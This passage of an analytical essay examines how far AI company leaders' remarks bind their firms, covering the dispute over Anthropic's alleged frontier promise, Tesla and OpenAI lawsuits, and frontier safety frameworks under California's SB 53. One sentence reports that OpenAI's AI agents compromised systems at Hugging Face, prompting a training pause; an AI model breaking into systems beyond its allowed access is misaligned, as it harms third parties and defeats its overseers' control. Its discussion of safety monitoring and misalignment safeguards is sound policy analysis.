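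How the company used the remark while it was popular also matters. Amodei's refusal to drop Anthropic's red lines brought the company admirers and, for a while, made its app the top free app in Apple's store. When Anthropic later sued the government for retaliating against its speech, the court treated Amodei's public statements as speech "on behalf of Anthropic". The government had also treated them that way, citing the chief executive's statements as a reason to distrust the company. A company that has accepted the benefits of a leader's words in this way can't easily call similar words personal once they cause it trouble.

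Finally, the timing of the label matters. If a speaker says "this is my own view" before giving it, listeners know how much weight to put on it. The note above the comments on "Pacing the Frontier" does this for its readers. A label added after a scandal comes too late for that, and the speaker has an obvious motive for adding it, though it may still be true. Amodei's account of a bad day is believable because the dates support it, but he gave it only after the memo had leaked. By then, his 2,000 or more employees had spent five days with no reason to think he didn't mean what he wrote.

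### Frank employees and powerful executives

There is a good case for letting people at AI companies use the label freely. They know more about the risks than almost anyone, and if employers had to approve every opinion, the public would hear very few of them. The 267 anonymous signers suggest that some employees already feared the consequences of speaking. In Anthropic's lawsuit, 38 employees of major AI companies warned the court that the government's actions could "chill open deliberation" about the technology. Treating every researcher's post as company policy creates similar pressure, because companies will respond by telling researchers to stop posting.

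Leaders also need to be able to think aloud inside their companies, and staff learn more from a chief executive who writes to them candidly than from one who has lawyers review everything first. If outsiders hold Amodei to every sentence of an angry message, he will probably write fewer such messages. Anthropic's employees would then know less about what he thinks, and the public would learn less from leaks.

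The objection to calling a chief executive's remark personal is that she can act on it. If a junior researcher says that a model ought to be shut down, the remark has no effect unless somebody with authority agrees, whereas if the chief executive says it, the person with authority may already have agreed. When the company calls her remark personal, listeners learn that it has not made a formal decision, which is useful, but they don't learn that she will decide differently when the time comes. Her private opinion may still be the best available forecast of company policy.

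The "personal view" label should therefore protect employees more than the people who run the company. A researcher who says "I speak for myself" has usually said enough, but a chief executive who says it about her own company's models should also say whether she intends to act on the view. If she says the view was unconsidered, she should consider it and say what she now thinks of each claim she made, which Amodei could have done in a paragraph.

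## Examine the reply that it was never a commitment

A chief executive can admit that she made a remark, meant it and spoke for her company, and still deny that it was a promise. The invented chief executive might say that "we will shut the project down" described her plan at the time. That reply leaves her listeners with no right to complain when she does something else, even if they quote her accurately.

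The reply is sometimes correct, because leaders talk about their plans far more often than they make promises. Whether it is correct depends on what listeners could fairly understand the remark to mean, so the useful evidence is the wording, the setting, and whether anyone acted on the remark with the speaker's knowledge. In the longest-running dispute of this kind, over whether Anthropic promised not to advance the frontier of AI capabilities, most of that evidence is in private conversations.

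### What people heard from Amodei

The frontier means the most capable models at a given time. Anthropic's founders said they needed models close to the frontier, because some dangers and some safety methods show up only in large systems. But a company that releases the best model pushes its rivals to hurry. It could avoid this by building strong models for research and selling only those no better than what competitors already offer. Many people who worried about AI safety believed Anthropic had promised to do this.

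The most important witness is Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor in Anthropic. After talking to Dario Amodei, he believed that the company had a "commitment to not meaningfully advance the frontier with a launch", according to a commenter who quotes him under *Anthropic AI made the right call*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Moskovitz's statement later disappeared from public view, but it survives in other people's quotations. It is good evidence that he thought he had heard a commitment, but weaker evidence of what Amodei said, because it gives Moskovitz's conclusion without quoting Amodei. The date of the conversation is also unclear, and if it took place after Moskovitz invested, he can't have invested because of it.

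Gwern Branwen, a pseudonymous writer on AI, gave a fuller account of a conversation he had with Amodei in late October 2022. As he remembered it, Anthropic would invest heavily in scaling and build models at or beyond the frontier for safety research, but would "only release access to second-best models" and let somebody else move first. He wrote this almost a year and a half later, after the argument had started, and called it "the same impression everyone else seems to have", so other people's recollections may have shaped his.

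The remaining testimony is hearsay. A critic of the company has reported that Nishad Singh, a former executive of the crypto exchange FTX and another early investor, had the same understanding, but did not quote him. A LessWrong commenter said that an Anthropic employee had called the idea widespread in 2022, but shared the employee's words only privately. These reports show that the belief was circulating, but not who started it.

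Amodei's public remarks are much better evidence because anyone can check them, but he promised less in them. On a Future of Life Institute podcast, he said "we shouldn't be racing ahead" or building models "way bigger than other orgs are building them", and that safety work needed models "reasonably close to state of the art". He later told the interviewer Dwarkesh Patel that Anthropic had not caused the acceleration that began in late 2022, and that afterwards "we did a lot of things to stay on the frontier". A listener could reasonably infer that Anthropic meant to stay level with other companies or slightly behind them, but these remarks don't rule out releasing a somewhat better model.

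Critics often quote a line from *Core Views on AI Safety*, an essay Anthropic published in March 2023: "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities". The essay gives this as the company's reason for generally not publishing research that makes models more capable, so the line concerns papers more than products. In the more relevant lines that follow, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in spring 2022, had put safety research ahead of a public release, and had begun deploying the model once it was less far ahead of what the public could already use. This is evidence of restraint, written a year before the dispute, but it describes one past decision and doesn't commit Anthropic to treating later models the same way.

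In a leaked pitch to investors, however, Anthropic predicted that the companies with the best models of 2025 and 2026 would be "too far ahead for anyone to catch up in subsequent cycles". Some critics concluded that Amodei must have misled either the investors or Moskovitz. Branwen disagreed, arguing that a company can train the best model, keep it private and still deter newcomers, who know it could release something better at any time. His reading is possible, but it is hard to imagine many investors putting billions into a company that planned to always sell the second-best product.

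### Claude 3 and the answers from Anthropic's staff

When Anthropic released Claude 3 in March 2024, it announced that the models set "new industry benchmarks across a wide range of cognitive tasks" and that the largest, Opus, "outperforms its peers on most of the common evaluation benchmarks". People who believed in the promise thought Anthropic had broken it and was publicizing the breach.

Evan Hubinger, who leads a safety team at Anthropic, answered them on LessWrong. He agreed that colleagues had talked about thinking carefully before releases and advancing capabilities for the sake of safety. But he wrote under *Anthropic AI made the right call* that it was always clear to him that "these were not commitments, just general thoughts about strategy". He attributed the episode to an honest miscommunication that had grown as people repeated it. Hubinger had talked regularly with senior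 staff before he joined in 2023, so his account carries some weight, but it can't establish what Amodei told Moskovitz, because he wasn't there. When another commenter urged him to ask Anthropic's leaders what they had promised to whom, he replied that he wasn't particularly concerned.

A LessWrong user later recalled other employees giving a slightly different answer at a social event. They said there had never been an explicit commitment, but that staying behind the frontier might have been among "our de facto strategic priorities at the time". That is a significant concession. If it was a real priority in 2022, Moskovitz and Branwen heard something true about the company, and the dispute is only about how firmly Amodei put it. The employees' reply addresses the charge of a broken promise, but it doesn't explain why nobody told Moskovitz that the priority had changed.

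After Anthropic released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, a LessWrong user reported asking the company whether it had a policy of not releasing models significantly beyond the state of the art. Anthropic reportedly said no, and added that it believed Claude 3 had been noticeably beyond the state of the art when it came out. This is the closest thing to an official answer, but it is secondhand, and Anthropic could have had such a policy in 2022 even if it had none in 2024.

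Hubinger also said that the strategy now rested on the Responsible Scaling Policy, which Anthropic had published in September 2023 (and has revised since). Under the supposed promise, a stronger model from OpenAI would have freed Anthropic to match it. The scaling policy instead ties a release to how dangerous the model is, and the original text explicitly ruled out using a rival's dangerous model as an excuse. A company could sensibly prefer the policy, but several readers who believed in the promise had read the policy as an addition to it, because Anthropic never explained that one had replaced the other.

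In late 2025, critics were still asking Anthropic's leaders to say openly whether the policy had changed. Amodei has since signed the statement "Pacing the Frontier", but it doesn't settle what he told an investor about Anthropic's releases.

### Six explanations and the evidence that would separate them

One LessWrong user listed six explanations for the gap between what Moskovitz and Branwen understood and what Anthropic did. They range from innocent to damning, and each would leave different evidence.

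| Explanation | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|
| The listeners heard more than Amodei said | Notes from 2022 with hedges such as "for now"; other investors who heard no commitment |
| He communicated badly, in an understandable way | Conflicting accounts from people he spoke to in the same weeks; a correction once he learned of the confusion |
| He meant it and later changed his mind | Internal plans from 2022 that treat it as a rule, then a dated decision to drop it |
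| He was vague on purpose, to reassure a major backer | Messages about how to satisfy such backers without tying the company's hands |
| He lied | Plans from the same weeks to release the leading model |
| He was fooling himself | Private notes in which he repeats the assurance beside plans that contradict it |

None of this material is public. The public evidence counts somewhat against the first explanation, because two quite different people who spoke to Amodei directly drew much the same conclusion. It fits the third explanation best. Anthropic did hold Claude back in 2022. OpenAI launched ChatGPT about a month after Branwen's conversation, and by the following March Anthropic was deploying its own model. An intention that faded as competition increased would also explain why Hubinger, who arrived in 2023, remembers a looser strategy than Branwen does. But deliberate vagueness would look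 much the same from outside, so the third explanation is only the most likely.

The conduct of Anthropic's staff matters as well as Amodei's motives. A commenter under *Anthropic AI made the right call* said that staff might have spread the belief themselves, noticed it and let it stand because it helped them, or failed to notice it. They could no longer claim not to have noticed after March 2024, when employees joined the argument. From then on, Anthropic could have ended most of the confusion with a paragraph on its website.

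### The case for Anthropic

Anthropic's defenders are right that the public record contains no promise to stay behind the frontier. One of them, writing on LessWrong, distinguished between current intentions, commitments that extreme events may override, and solemn vows. He thought critics were treating an offhand line in an essay and a couple of private impressions as a solemn vow, and that people who built strong expectations on so little were themselves to blame. Critics answered that they had formed their belief over years of conversations with Anthropic's staff and had collected the quotations only afterwards. The defender conceded that an investor or employee who had made a substantial commitment because of the impression would have a more serious complaint.

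Others argued that Claude 3 kept the promise, if there was one. It barely beat the original GPT-4 on many tests, and Anthropic acknowledged in a footnote to its own comparison that a newer version of GPT-4 scored higher than the figures shown. One person who made this argument then used Claude 3 for a day, found it noticeably better at coding and mathematics, and concluded instead that it advanced the frontier "at least a little". A small advance could still fit Moskovitz's version of the promise, which included the word "meaningfully". But according to its reported answer in June, Anthropic itself thought Claude 3 had been noticeably ahead, which makes this defense harder to use.

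Commenters under the same post also disagreed about whether the launch announcement should count. One was willing to discount it as marketing, since every company exaggerates its products. Another replied that this would let Anthropic "weasel itself out of almost any commitment". The second commenter is right about enforcement. If a company announces that it has done what it supposedly promised not to do, people who relied on the promise have to object then, because they may never get clearer evidence.

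The post defends the release by arguing that more competition could slow the leader down. If OpenAI alone has the best model, investors give it X billion dollars, but if several companies have equally good models, each gets a fraction of that and future profits look smaller. That may be true (commenters doubted it), but it is an argument for breaking the promise and has no bearing on whether Amodei made one.

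Finally, some readers didn't believe the promise because they thought no company with billions in investment would keep it for long. That is a good reason not to have relied on it, but a poor reason to think nobody made it, particularly in 2022, before ChatGPT showed how much money was at stake.

### Tesla's puffery defense

Companies make the same reply in court, where judges have to rule on it. Tesla had questioned the recordings of Elon Musk in the Huang case, but when shareholders and customers sued over his statements about automated driving, it argued that his words were too vague or too hopeful for anyone to rely on.

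Tesla's lawyers argued in the shareholders' lawsuit that some of the claims were puffery. Electrek's *Elon Musk celebrates winning lawsuit over Tesla self-driving claims with embarrassing defense* mocked this defense because it amounts to saying that nobody should take the claims seriously. The judge dismissed the case in September 2024. She found that most of the statements were protected forecasts, too general to sue over, or not false when Musk made them, according to Bloomberg Law's *Tesla, Musk Get Investor Lawsuit Over Self-Driving Tech Tossed* (2024).

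The Ninth Circuit upheld the dismissal in December 2025 without relying on puffery. The court held in *Oakland County Voluntary Employees' Beneficiary Association v. Tesla Inc* (2025) that at least four of Musk's eight statements about timing were clearly opinions, and that the investors had not adequately alleged that he disbelieved them. It read his safety claims as meaning that a driver is safer with the technology than without it. The case covered statements from 2019 to 2023, so it did not address the 2016 remarks at issue in the Huang case. The panel refused to rehear the case in January 2026, as Mealey's *9th Circuit Won't Rehear Case Alleging Tesla Misled About Self-Driving Technology* (2026) reported.

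The customers had bought a "full self-driving" package. Tesla had said since 2016 that its new cars had all the hardware they would need to drive themselves. "Mere failure to realize a long-term, aspirational goal is not fraud," its lawyers wrote in a motion quoted by Electrek. "Aspirational" is a reasonable word for a target date for driverless cars, but it does not suit a claim about hardware the cars already have.

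In August 2025 a judge allowed many of these customers to sue as a group. Tushnet's *class certification partly granted in Tesla self-driving case* (2025) explains why the judge treated two of the claims differently. The hardware claim had been on Tesla's website for almost eight years, and nearly every buyer of the package would probably have seen it there. Musk's prediction that a Tesla would soon drive itself across the country had appeared only four times, and one of his tweets about it drew around 300 engagements. A few customers testified that they had taken the hardware claim as puffery. The judge said their testimony didn't settle the matter, because the test is what would matter to a reasonable consumer.

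An appeals court threw out the order in October 2026, as Claims Journal's *Appeals Court Blocks Class Actions Over Tesla's Self-Driving Claims* (2026) reported. The court found no proof that every member of the group had seen the same website statement, according to Law360's *9th Circ. Decertifies Tesla 'Full Self-Driving' False Ad Classes*. The drivers have asked the full court to reconsider.

Tesla has so far done well in both cases, but neither appeal decided that a reasonable person would have ignored Musk. The shareholders had to show that he made a false statement with fraudulent intent or extreme recklessness, and the customers had to show that they had all seen the same claim. A reader judging a walk-back doesn't have to prove either, and can accept that Musk honestly believed his forecasts while still giving his next one less weight.

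### The "founding agreement" in Musk v. OpenAI

Musk was on the other side of the argument in early 2024, when he sued OpenAI, which he had co-founded. He alleged that Altman and Brockman had broken a founding agreement to run OpenAI as a nonprofit and release its AI publicly. OpenAI answered in March that there was no such agreement, "or any agreement at all with Musk", and called it "a fiction Musk has conjured", as quoted in Engadget's *OpenAI says Elon Musk's lawsuit allegations are 'incoherent'*. In a second filing that month, OpenAI called the agreement "make-believe", according to Local News Matters.

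OpenAI denied only that there was a contract. Its founders could still have told Musk, repeatedly and sincerely, that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit without making an agreement that a court would enforce. Musk seems to have seen the weakness of his contract claim, because he dropped the first suit and filed a broader one in federal court that August. According to Fortune (2024), OpenAI's lawyers noted that the "carcass" of the founding agreement now appeared in lowercase at the back of the complaint.

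At the trial in spring 2026, jurors heard three weeks of evidence about OpenAI's early years, including entries from Brockman's personal journal. By then Musk's main claims were unjust enrichment and breach of charitable trust, meaning that OpenAI's leaders had abandoned the charitable purpose he had given money for. On 18 May the nine jurors took less than two hours to decide that he had sued too late. They did not go beyond the first question on the verdict form, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). Fortune (2026) reported that the judge agreed and dismissed the claims, and that Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal.

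OpenAI therefore won without a finding on what its founders had promised, so the verdict does not prove that they promised nothing or that the jury excused a broken promise.

Musk testified that he delayed suing because he believed Altman's reassurances over the years, according to IBTimes UK's *Jury Throws Out Musk's OpenAI Lawsuit in Under Two Hours*. If so, he relied on private assurances both when he backed OpenAI and when he began to doubt it, and the second time may have led him to sue too late.

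### Getting a private assurance on the record

Private assurances are the easiest remarks to disown. They are usually unwritten, so the speaker and the listener can each remember a version that suits them. Few people hear them, and those who do often have reasons to stay quiet, such as a job or an investment. The speaker can also tell a safety-minded donor that the company will hang back and tell a venture fund that it will lead, and neither may find out for years. Even an honest speaker will stress different things to different people. And because a private plan isn't published, nobody outside notices when it changes.

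Moskovitz could have protected himself with a short email on the day of the conversation: "I understood you to say that Anthropic won't release a model that meaningfully advances the frontier. Is that right, and is it a commitment?" If the answer was yes, he would have had the commitment in writing. If it was a correction, such as "that's our plan for now", he would have known how much weight to put on the remark. Getting no answer would also have been informative, and he would still have had a dated record of what he thought he had heard, which is better evidence than a memory about two years later.

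A few further questions are worth asking in the same message:

- What would count as breaking it? "Meaningfully advance" needs a test, for example a lead over every available model on a named set of benchmarks.
- Who can change it, and will they tell me? One LessWrong commenter suggested a useful middle category, in which a company follows a policy until it changes its mind and promises to announce the change.
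- Can I repeat this publicly? A leader who says no may have a good commercial reason, but other listeners will then be unable to compare notes.

An investor has more power than most listeners and can ask for the assurance as a term of the deal. An employee can ask before accepting a job. Someone without such power can still apply another LessWrong commenter's rule and hear any company's assurance as "we think right now that we'll want to do this", unless they can sue over it or get a regulator to impose a fine. That is probably too cynical about people who keep their word even when it hurts them, but it is a safe assumption for anyone about to commit money or years of work because of a conversation.

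## Check the claim that only published documents count

A company can also answer a troublesome remark by pointing to a document. When people ask about the invented chief executive's promise to shut a project down, a spokesperson may reply that the safety framework sets out what the company will do, and that nobody should look for policy in a podcast. The framework probably describes the company's policy. But the spokesperson is also claiming that the chief executive's remark doesn't count, and this needs separate support, such as a clause in the framework, a rule of law or the company's past conduct.

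The claim that only published documents count resembles a merger clause, a term in many contracts in which both sides agree that the written text is their whole agreement. Neither side can then rely on something a salesperson said in conversation. A merger clause works because both sides accept it, but a company writes its safety framework alone, without the public's agreement.

### What the frameworks provide

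Neither Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) nor OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) contains a clause that makes only published documents binding, and neither mentions leaders' interviews or posts. The governance sections of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* have no such clause either. xAI (2025) opened its December framework by stating that the framework complied with California law and that the company would keep adjusting it.

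| Framework | How firmly it binds | Who may change it | Legal obligations | Remarks made elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | A "voluntary framework" and "living document" that mixes commitments with goals | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose; the board approves after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust | Left to separate documents | No mention |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | A "living document" with firm requirements at set thresholds | An advisory group recommends; the chief executive or a delegate decides; the board may reverse | Covered since May 2026 by a separate document | No mention |
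| Google, April 2026 | "We may change our approach over time" | Unnamed "corporate governance bodies" review updates | No disclaimer in the governance section | No mention in the governance section |
| Meta, April 2026 | Mostly "we will", with an annual review | Director of Alignment and Risk, under the Chief AI Officer | No disclaimer in the governance section | No mention in the governance section |
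| xAI, December 2025 | xAI "plans to continuously review and adjust" it | The opening names nobody | Declares compliance with California law | No mention in the opening |

xAI's row may date fastest. In August 2025 xAI (2025) described procedures that it "may utilize", and in June 2026 xAI (2026) replaced the December text with another version, its third in under a year.

The spokesperson's best support is the rules on changing a framework. Anthropic's board has to approve changes to its policy, and the company has to publish them by the day they take effect, so the chief executive cannot amend the policy on a podcast. A remark there may still be a commitment, since a company can promise more than its policy requires. In April, Anthropic (2026) clarified that it remained free to pause development in any circumstances it thought appropriate, so a chief executive who promises a pause that the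 policy doesn't require isn't contradicting the policy.

The frameworks also leave the hardest decisions to the leaders who make these remarks. Under Anthropic's policy, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally make the "ultimate determination" on whether a risk assessment is adequate. The board and the trust must also approve if the case for going ahead rests heavily on how much risk rivals already create. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate makes all final decisions, including whether to accept any remaining risk, and can act without the internal safety group. At Meta, the Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk approves deployment. When a policy depends on a leader's judgment, what she says publicly about how she would decide is some of the best evidence of what the policy means in practice.

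Google doesn't name a decision-maker and refers throughout to "the appropriate governance function", so an outsider can't tell whose remarks would be informative. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* calls the new governance section thin and finds limited accountability to outsiders.

Some statements in a framework can also be much more binding than others. Anthropic lists some actions under the heading "commitments", describes the goals in its safety roadmap as "not hard commitments", and says it cannot commit to following its industry-wide recommendations unilaterally. A spokesperson who cites "our policy" should therefore say which part they mean.

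### Which published document?

Two of the companies have more than one such document. In May 2026 OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it called its official framework under California's AI transparency law and a summary of its European framework. OpenAI (2026) said that the older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation for managing the most serious risks and included practices that go beyond the law.

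In the Preparedness Framework, "severe harm" means the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The newer framework covers risks that a model will materially contribute to more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in losses from a single incident. It is broader in that respect, but it mostly promises "appropriate" safeguards, while the older text requires OpenAI to have particular safeguards at particular thresholds. OpenAI's legal department oversees changes to the newer text.

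Anthropic divides its documents in a similar way. It keeps its scaling policy for the risks it considers most important and deals with California's requirements in a separate compliance framework. This is reasonable, since a legal definition may not suit engineers. But a company with two documents could answer a complaint about the voluntary one by saying that the law concerns the other, and a complaint about the legal one by saying that its real ambitions are in the voluntary one. A company that says "our framework governs" therefore hasn't fully answered a complaint unless it names the document it means.

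Anthropic has also honored a commitment that was in neither. When it launched Claude Opus 4.5, it promised to write a sabotage risk report for every future frontier model that was clearly more capable. In February 2026 it decided that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold at which its scaling policy required a similar analysis. It published the report anyway, saying this was "consistent with that commitment". This shows that Anthropic can bind itself outside its main policy, but not that it feels bound by its executives' interviews, because the promise was a company statement at a product launch.

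Meta has described its framework in firmer words than those in the framework itself. Under the framework, if a model would substantially contribute to a catastrophic threat, Meta "would deploy or develop" it once safeguards were in place. Meta's *Scaling How We Build and Test Our Most Advanced AI* (2026), a blog post announcing the framework, refers to "only deploying models when they meet the standards". The difference is small, but many more people will read the post than the framework, and Meta would have trouble telling them that the post didn't count.

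### The prospectus rule

Securities law has a real version of the claim. A prospectus describes a company to potential buyers of its newly offered shares. In the United States, it usually states that investors should rely only on the information it contains, and that the company has authorized nobody to give them anything different.

In return for accepting this limit, investors who bought the shares can generally recover losses from the company if the prospectus contains a serious misstatement, without proving that the company meant to deceive them. The law also restricts what a company may say elsewhere while it is selling shares, because an enthusiastic interview can amount to an offer that leaves out the risks.

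Google ran into this restriction in August 2004, when Playboy published an interview with its founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, days before the shares went on sale. Google amended its prospectus to include the whole interview as an appendix. It also warned that if a court found the interview had broken securities law, the company might have to buy back shares from investors at the price they had paid, plus interest.

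Google had to include its founders' interview in the prospectus, where investors could read it alongside the risks and corrections. The rule that investors should rely on the prospectus did not allow the company to disregard the interview. Companies have since been given more freedom to speak during an offering, but they may still have to file an interview with regulators.

The same test works on any share offering by an AI company. The standard sentence about relying only on the prospectus will probably be near the front, and it covers interviews and posts only by implication, if at all. Investors learn more when the company names, reproduces or corrects a particular remark, because they then know which words it is disowning. The standard sentence is also meant only for people deciding whether to buy shares, so it gives a regulator, an employee or a ChatGPT user no reason to ignore what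 a chief executive said about safety.

AI companies present their safety frameworks as authoritative, as they would a prospectus, but take on little of the liability. Someone harmed by relying on a framework would have a much harder time in court than a shareholder misled by a prospectus. A company that wants people to rely only on its framework ought to offer them comparable protection.

### Anthropic's revision of February 2026

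The spokesperson assumes that the document is a firmer commitment than the remark. Anthropic's policy is a good test of that assumption because the company's staff had pointed to it during the dispute over whether Anthropic had promised to stay behind the frontier.

A 2025 version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* allowed the company to deploy a model if its abilities were far enough below a danger threshold, or if they had passed the threshold and the required safeguards were in place. Neither condition depended on what competitors did. Anthropic summarizes the earlier policy as a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

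The version that took effect on 24 February made the commitment to delay depend on competitors. In the current text, Anthropic promises to delay development or deployment as needed in two situations:

- Anthropic has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It must then have a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, but the duty ends if it no longer believes that it has a significant lead.
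- Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that the risk is contained. It must then match or exceed their efforts to reduce risk.

A model counts as "highly capable" here if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or if AI progress doubles in speed, plausibly because of automated research. A model that could help design a new biological weapon would not qualify for that reason alone.

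Suppose the invented chief executive worked under this policy when her model failed its bioweapons test. The policy would require at least the protections Anthropic already uses against such misuse, including classifiers that block dangerous requests. It would also require the company to study the most worrying threats and share recommendations with policymakers. It would not require a delay, though Anthropic writes that it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the commitments don't cover. Her podcast remark, "we will shut the project down", is much firmer than the policy's wording on pausing.

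Other frameworks would lead to different answers. OpenAI's framework calls for the company to "halt further development" of a model with the most dangerous level of biological capability until it has specified adequate safeguards. Google's allows an external release once the company judges the remaining risk acceptable, and the company can consider whether similar models with few protections are already available. When a company replies "see our framework," it may be withdrawing nearly all of a remark or hardly any of it, and readers have to check the framework to find out.

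Anthropic justified the revision by arguing that one company's restraint may not make the world safer. If it paused while less careful developers carried on, they would set the pace and Anthropic would lose its ability to do safety research. This is a serious argument, although Anthropic concedes that the situation "has not yet arisen". A commenter under *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a forum thread about the revision, replied that Anthropic had presented the old policy as unconditional and that making it conditional was a "massive" change. The commenter is right about its size. Anthropic did not hide the change, and it keeps the earlier versions on its website, but anyone who had relied on the old condition still lost it.

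Anthropic issued four more versions afterwards, by 8 July. Most of the changes were small, and some tightened the policy, such as one that allowed the Long-Term Benefit Trust to demand an outside review. Another change reduced the number of employees entitled to see fully unredacted risk reports, from all staff with regular clearance to at least 200 people. A leader's remark can also go out of date, but its wording stays the same.

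### OpenAI's reading of its own framework

California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, took effect in January 2026. It requires large developers to publish a framework for catastrophic risks and to comply with it. If they make a material change to the framework, they must publish the change and a justification within 30 days. The law therefore binds a company to its published framework until the company changes it.

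The first public dispute came in February, after OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it treated as having "High" cybersecurity capability. The Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by skipping misalignment safeguards that its framework required. OpenAI replied that the framework required them only when a model combined High cybersecurity capability with long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out a long series of harmful actions without human direction. It said the model had not shown such autonomy but conceded that the framework's wording was ambiguous.

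The wording is public, so readers can compare both interpretations with it.

| Passage in the Preparedness Framework | What it provides | Which side it helps |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for High cybersecurity capability | Requires safeguards against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" | The Midas Project, since it doesn't mention autonomy |
| Description of the cybersecurity risk | Warns of models that could bypass OpenAI's controls "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy | OpenAI, since it links this danger to autonomy |
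| Response to long-range autonomy | Requires a misalignment report if a model has High capability in any main risk category | Either, depending on whether its place under "autonomy" limits it |

The Midas Project has the better reading of the first passage. A reader would normally expect a condition to appear beside the duty it limits, but OpenAI put its condition about autonomy in the column that explains the risk rather than the one that lists the safeguards. The phrase had been in the framework since April 2025, though, so OpenAI did not invent the link to autonomy after the complaint.

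The wording can't prove that OpenAI broke the law. The duty applies only to large-scale internal deployment, and outsiders don't know exactly how OpenAI used the model internally or what protections it had.

OpenAI's reply was a clarification, like Altman's and Bowman's posts, and it narrowed what the framework seemed to require. When an executive narrows a remark this way, people notice that she is interpreting her own words, and a company that interprets its own framework deserves the same scrutiny. Three months later, OpenAI named the new Frontier Governance Framework as its official text under SB 53, and the disputed requirement isn't in it.

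### A halt that was partly a pause

A tougher test came in the summer. OpenAI's framework has an unusually blunt rule for a model with "Critical" cybersecurity capability, such as one that can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. OpenAI must "halt further development" until it has specified safeguards and security standards for such a model.

In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (7 August 2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out this level for its upcoming Astra model. It said it had created the framework "to give us a guide". It also announced a partial pause, covering internal activities involving Astra that did not yet meet stricter security requirements, and said it was taking other steps so that further development could happen safely.

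By 1 September OpenAI had concluded that Astra did reach the Critical level. *Path to Astra* (2026) reported that OpenAI had delayed parts of the model's development and release. The company had also paused some training for two weeks after a separate incident in which its AI agents compromised systems at the AI company Hugging Face. Smaller-scale work then continued under stricter controls, and a large training run restarted on 28 August.

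OpenAI could say that it complied. In early August it had only failed to rule out the Critical level, and the framework calls for a halt only until OpenAI has specified suitable safeguards, which the September post arguably does. But most people who read "halt further development" would expect a complete stop, then a published standard, then a restart. OpenAI also expected, when it wrote the framework, to update it before any model became this capable, yet in September it was still applying the 2025 threshold.

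The framework did affect OpenAI's actions. The company disclosed an alarming result the day after reaching its conclusion, held back some work and tested its protections before release. Without a written threshold, it might have done less, and outsiders would have had little to compare its conduct with. Still, the published word "halt" needed about as much interpretation as an executive's "we will shut it down".

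### The case for relying on documents

Several people usually check a framework before a company publishes it, whereas a leader in an interview has a few seconds to choose her words. The framework also has a date and a version number. If a leader says one thing in March and another in June, listeners may not know which statement is current, but anyone can find Anthropic's policy of 8 July and see how it differs from the previous version.

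Precise wording also makes small failures visible. In October 2024, Anthropic admitted that it had completed a set of evaluations three days after its three-month deadline. If an executive had only promised to "test regularly", nobody could have identified a three-day delay. Anthropic responded by extending the interval to six months, so a company can still loosen a precise rule, although everyone can see the change.

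Outsiders can compare documents systematically, too. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores each company's framework against 65 weighted criteria drawn from risk management in AI and in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Nobody could score a few hundred podcast answers this way. Documents also help employees. Anthropic's staff can anonymously report a suspected breach of the scaling policy, and the company promises to investigate. The policy sets up no such process for reporting that a promise made in an interview was broken.

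A vague document deserves little more weight than a vague remark. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomed the clearer structure of the 2025 version but concluded that it "isn't much of a commitment", partly because OpenAI generally did not say how confident it had to be that its safeguards worked.

These are good reasons to prefer a framework when it conflicts with a remark, or when someone wants to know the company's settled procedure. They are weaker reasons to disregard a remark on a point the framework doesn't cover.

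### Who decides what others may rely on

The main objection is that a company cannot choose which of its public statements other people rely on. It can say which text it considers authoritative, but it can't have its chief executive reassure senators, customers and job applicants and then announce that only the published document counted.

US law generally supports this objection. In 2013 Tesla told investors that they could find company news on Elon Musk's Twitter account. When he tweeted in 2018 that he had "funding secured" to take Tesla private, the securities regulator sued, even though the claim was not in a formal filing. Musk and Tesla each paid $20 million to settle, without admitting wrongdoing.

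SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer to make "a materially false or misleading statement about catastrophic risk from its frontier models" or about how it manages that risk. It separately bars large developers from making false or misleading statements about whether they comply with their own frameworks. Neither rule is limited to published documents. The law exempts statements made in good faith that were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest mistake in an interview probably wouldn't be a violation. California's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for each violation.

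This makes the spokesperson's reply risky. If the invented chief executive tells an audience that her company will shut down a model that fails its bioweapons test, she is describing how it manages a catastrophic risk. If the spokesperson then says that the framework has always governed and contains no such rule, the company has more or less admitted that her description was wrong when she gave it. It would then need to show that she spoke reasonably and in good faith. A plain retraction, such as "that was our plan in March, and we changed it in June", would be less risky.

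Consumer protection law also covers more than formal policies. The Federal Trade Commission asks whether a company's claims, wherever they appear, are likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to them. In October 2026 the agency confirmed that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI, reportedly for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies, according to CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It later demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. The agency can therefore compare what the companies told the public with what their leaders knew, but its inquiry is not a finding that anyone misled consumers.

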